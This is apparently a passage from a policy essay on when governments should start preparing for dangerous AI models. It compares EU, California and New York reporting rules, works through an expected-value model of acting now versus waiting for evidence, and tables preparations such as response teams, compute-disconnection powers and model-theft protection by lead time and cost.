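| EU Code of Practice | Developers estimate when they will have a model above the highest risk tier they have reached so far | Developers include a margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| SB 53 | No requirement | No requirement | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
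| RAISE Act | No requirement | No requirement | Within 72 hours |

The forecasts under the EU code could be very useful to a planner because developers must explain their assumptions and can give a range or a probability distribution. But each developer defines its own risk tiers and chooses its own safety margin, so two companies could follow the code and give dates for quite different dangers. The two American laws require developers to publish how they assess dangerous capabilities, but also let them set the thresholds.

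Incident reports are late triggers, because the harm may already have happened. Reporting within 72 hours instead of 15 days would help an existing response team, which could reach the hospital 12 days earlier. It would make almost no difference if ministers had not yet started building the team, which takes 730 days. None of the three rules obliges a government to start preparing when a model crosses a threshold, so ministers would have to make that commitment themselves.

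### What waiting is worth

Xavier describes the choice between acting and waiting as an "evidence dilemma", a term from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Governments that act too early may lock in weak or badly designed measures, while those that wait for better evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

Suppose a preparation costs 20 and would prevent harm worth 100 if AI progress is fast, and ministers think there is a 30% chance of that. Building it now has an expected net benefit of 10. If they could wait a year, learn whether progress was fast and still finish in time, they would spend the money only if it was, and the expected net benefit would rise to 24. The extra 14 comes from the 70% chance of saving 20.

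If the delay means that the preparation arrives too late to prevent some of the harm, waiting is worth less. Let p be the chance of fast progress, x the extra harm the delay would allow, and C the money ministers could not get back if they built the preparation and did not need it. They should wait if

p × x < (1 − p) × C

In the example, waiting is better if the extra harm it would allow is less than about 47. If ministers could recover half the cost by cancelling, the limit would fall to 23, so they have less reason to wait when a preparation is easy to undo.

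Irreversible harm makes x larger. A developer that loses a model to thieves can't get every copy back, however much it later spends on security. Some precautions are hard to reverse too. If a licensing law drives startups out of business, repealing it may not bring them back.

The calculation assumes that a year of waiting would settle the question. If ministers would be just as uncertain next December, waiting would only save them a year's costs. They should therefore decide what they expect to learn, and from which test, before they agree to wait.

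### Which preparations can wait

Few preparations have a recorded lead time, but one Anthropic project to find weaknesses in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons does. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic set the goal on 19 February 2026, expected to need until January 2027, and finished on 6 October. Seven and a half months is quick for a research project that Anthropic had only moderate confidence in completing, but on METR's current trend, the time horizon of AI models would grow more than fourfold in that period.

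The other lead times in this table are rough guesses, as are the costs.

| Preparation | Lead time | Cost | If ministers or developers change their minds | Whether it can wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency contacts at developers | Weeks | Very low | Easy to drop | It could, but waiting saves almost nothing |
| Legal power to disconnect rented computers | 1 to 2 years | Low until someone uses it | Parliament can repeal it | Pass the law now and use it only in an emergency |
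| Core response team | 2 years | Moderate | Most specialists can return to other jobs | Only with more than two years of warning |
| Thirty more specialists | 6 months, once the core team exists | Moderate | Most can return to other jobs | Yes, until a model passes the hospital test |
| Better safeguards against misuse | 7.5 months in Anthropic's case | Moderate | The research may remain useful | Develop them now and switch them on at a threshold |
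| Protection against model theft | A year or more | High | Developers can relax it, but can't undo a theft | No, it has to be ready before the dangerous model exists |
| Strict licensing law | 1 to 2 years | High for startups | Parliament can repeal it, but some firms may be gone | Draft it now and pass it on stronger evidence |

When to start the core team is the hardest of these decisions. Suppose again that models become dangerous at 2,000 hours, that the team costs £10 million a year, and that each year without it after that point causes a net loss of £90 million. Compared with starting immediately, waiting 19 months would save about £16 million at the slower rate of progress and lose about £140 million at the faster one. If ministers had to commit now to one or the other, they should wait only if they gave the faster rate less than a 10% chance.

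They could instead wait six months and look at METR's results again. The horizon would then be about 86 hours at the faster rate and 49 at the slower one, which might be far enough apart to show which rate is right. If progress were fast, the delay would have cost £45 million. If it were slow, they could keep waiting and eventually save the full £16 million. Waiting six months would be better if they gave the faster rate less than about a 27% chance.

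METR's latest measurement is the faster rate, so ministers would need good evidence to put the chance of that rate so low. Naam's data on real work might persuade some of them, but four months of results from one company would be a weak reason to delay the core team. Ministers could still leave the thirty extra specialists in their present jobs until a model broke into the test network.
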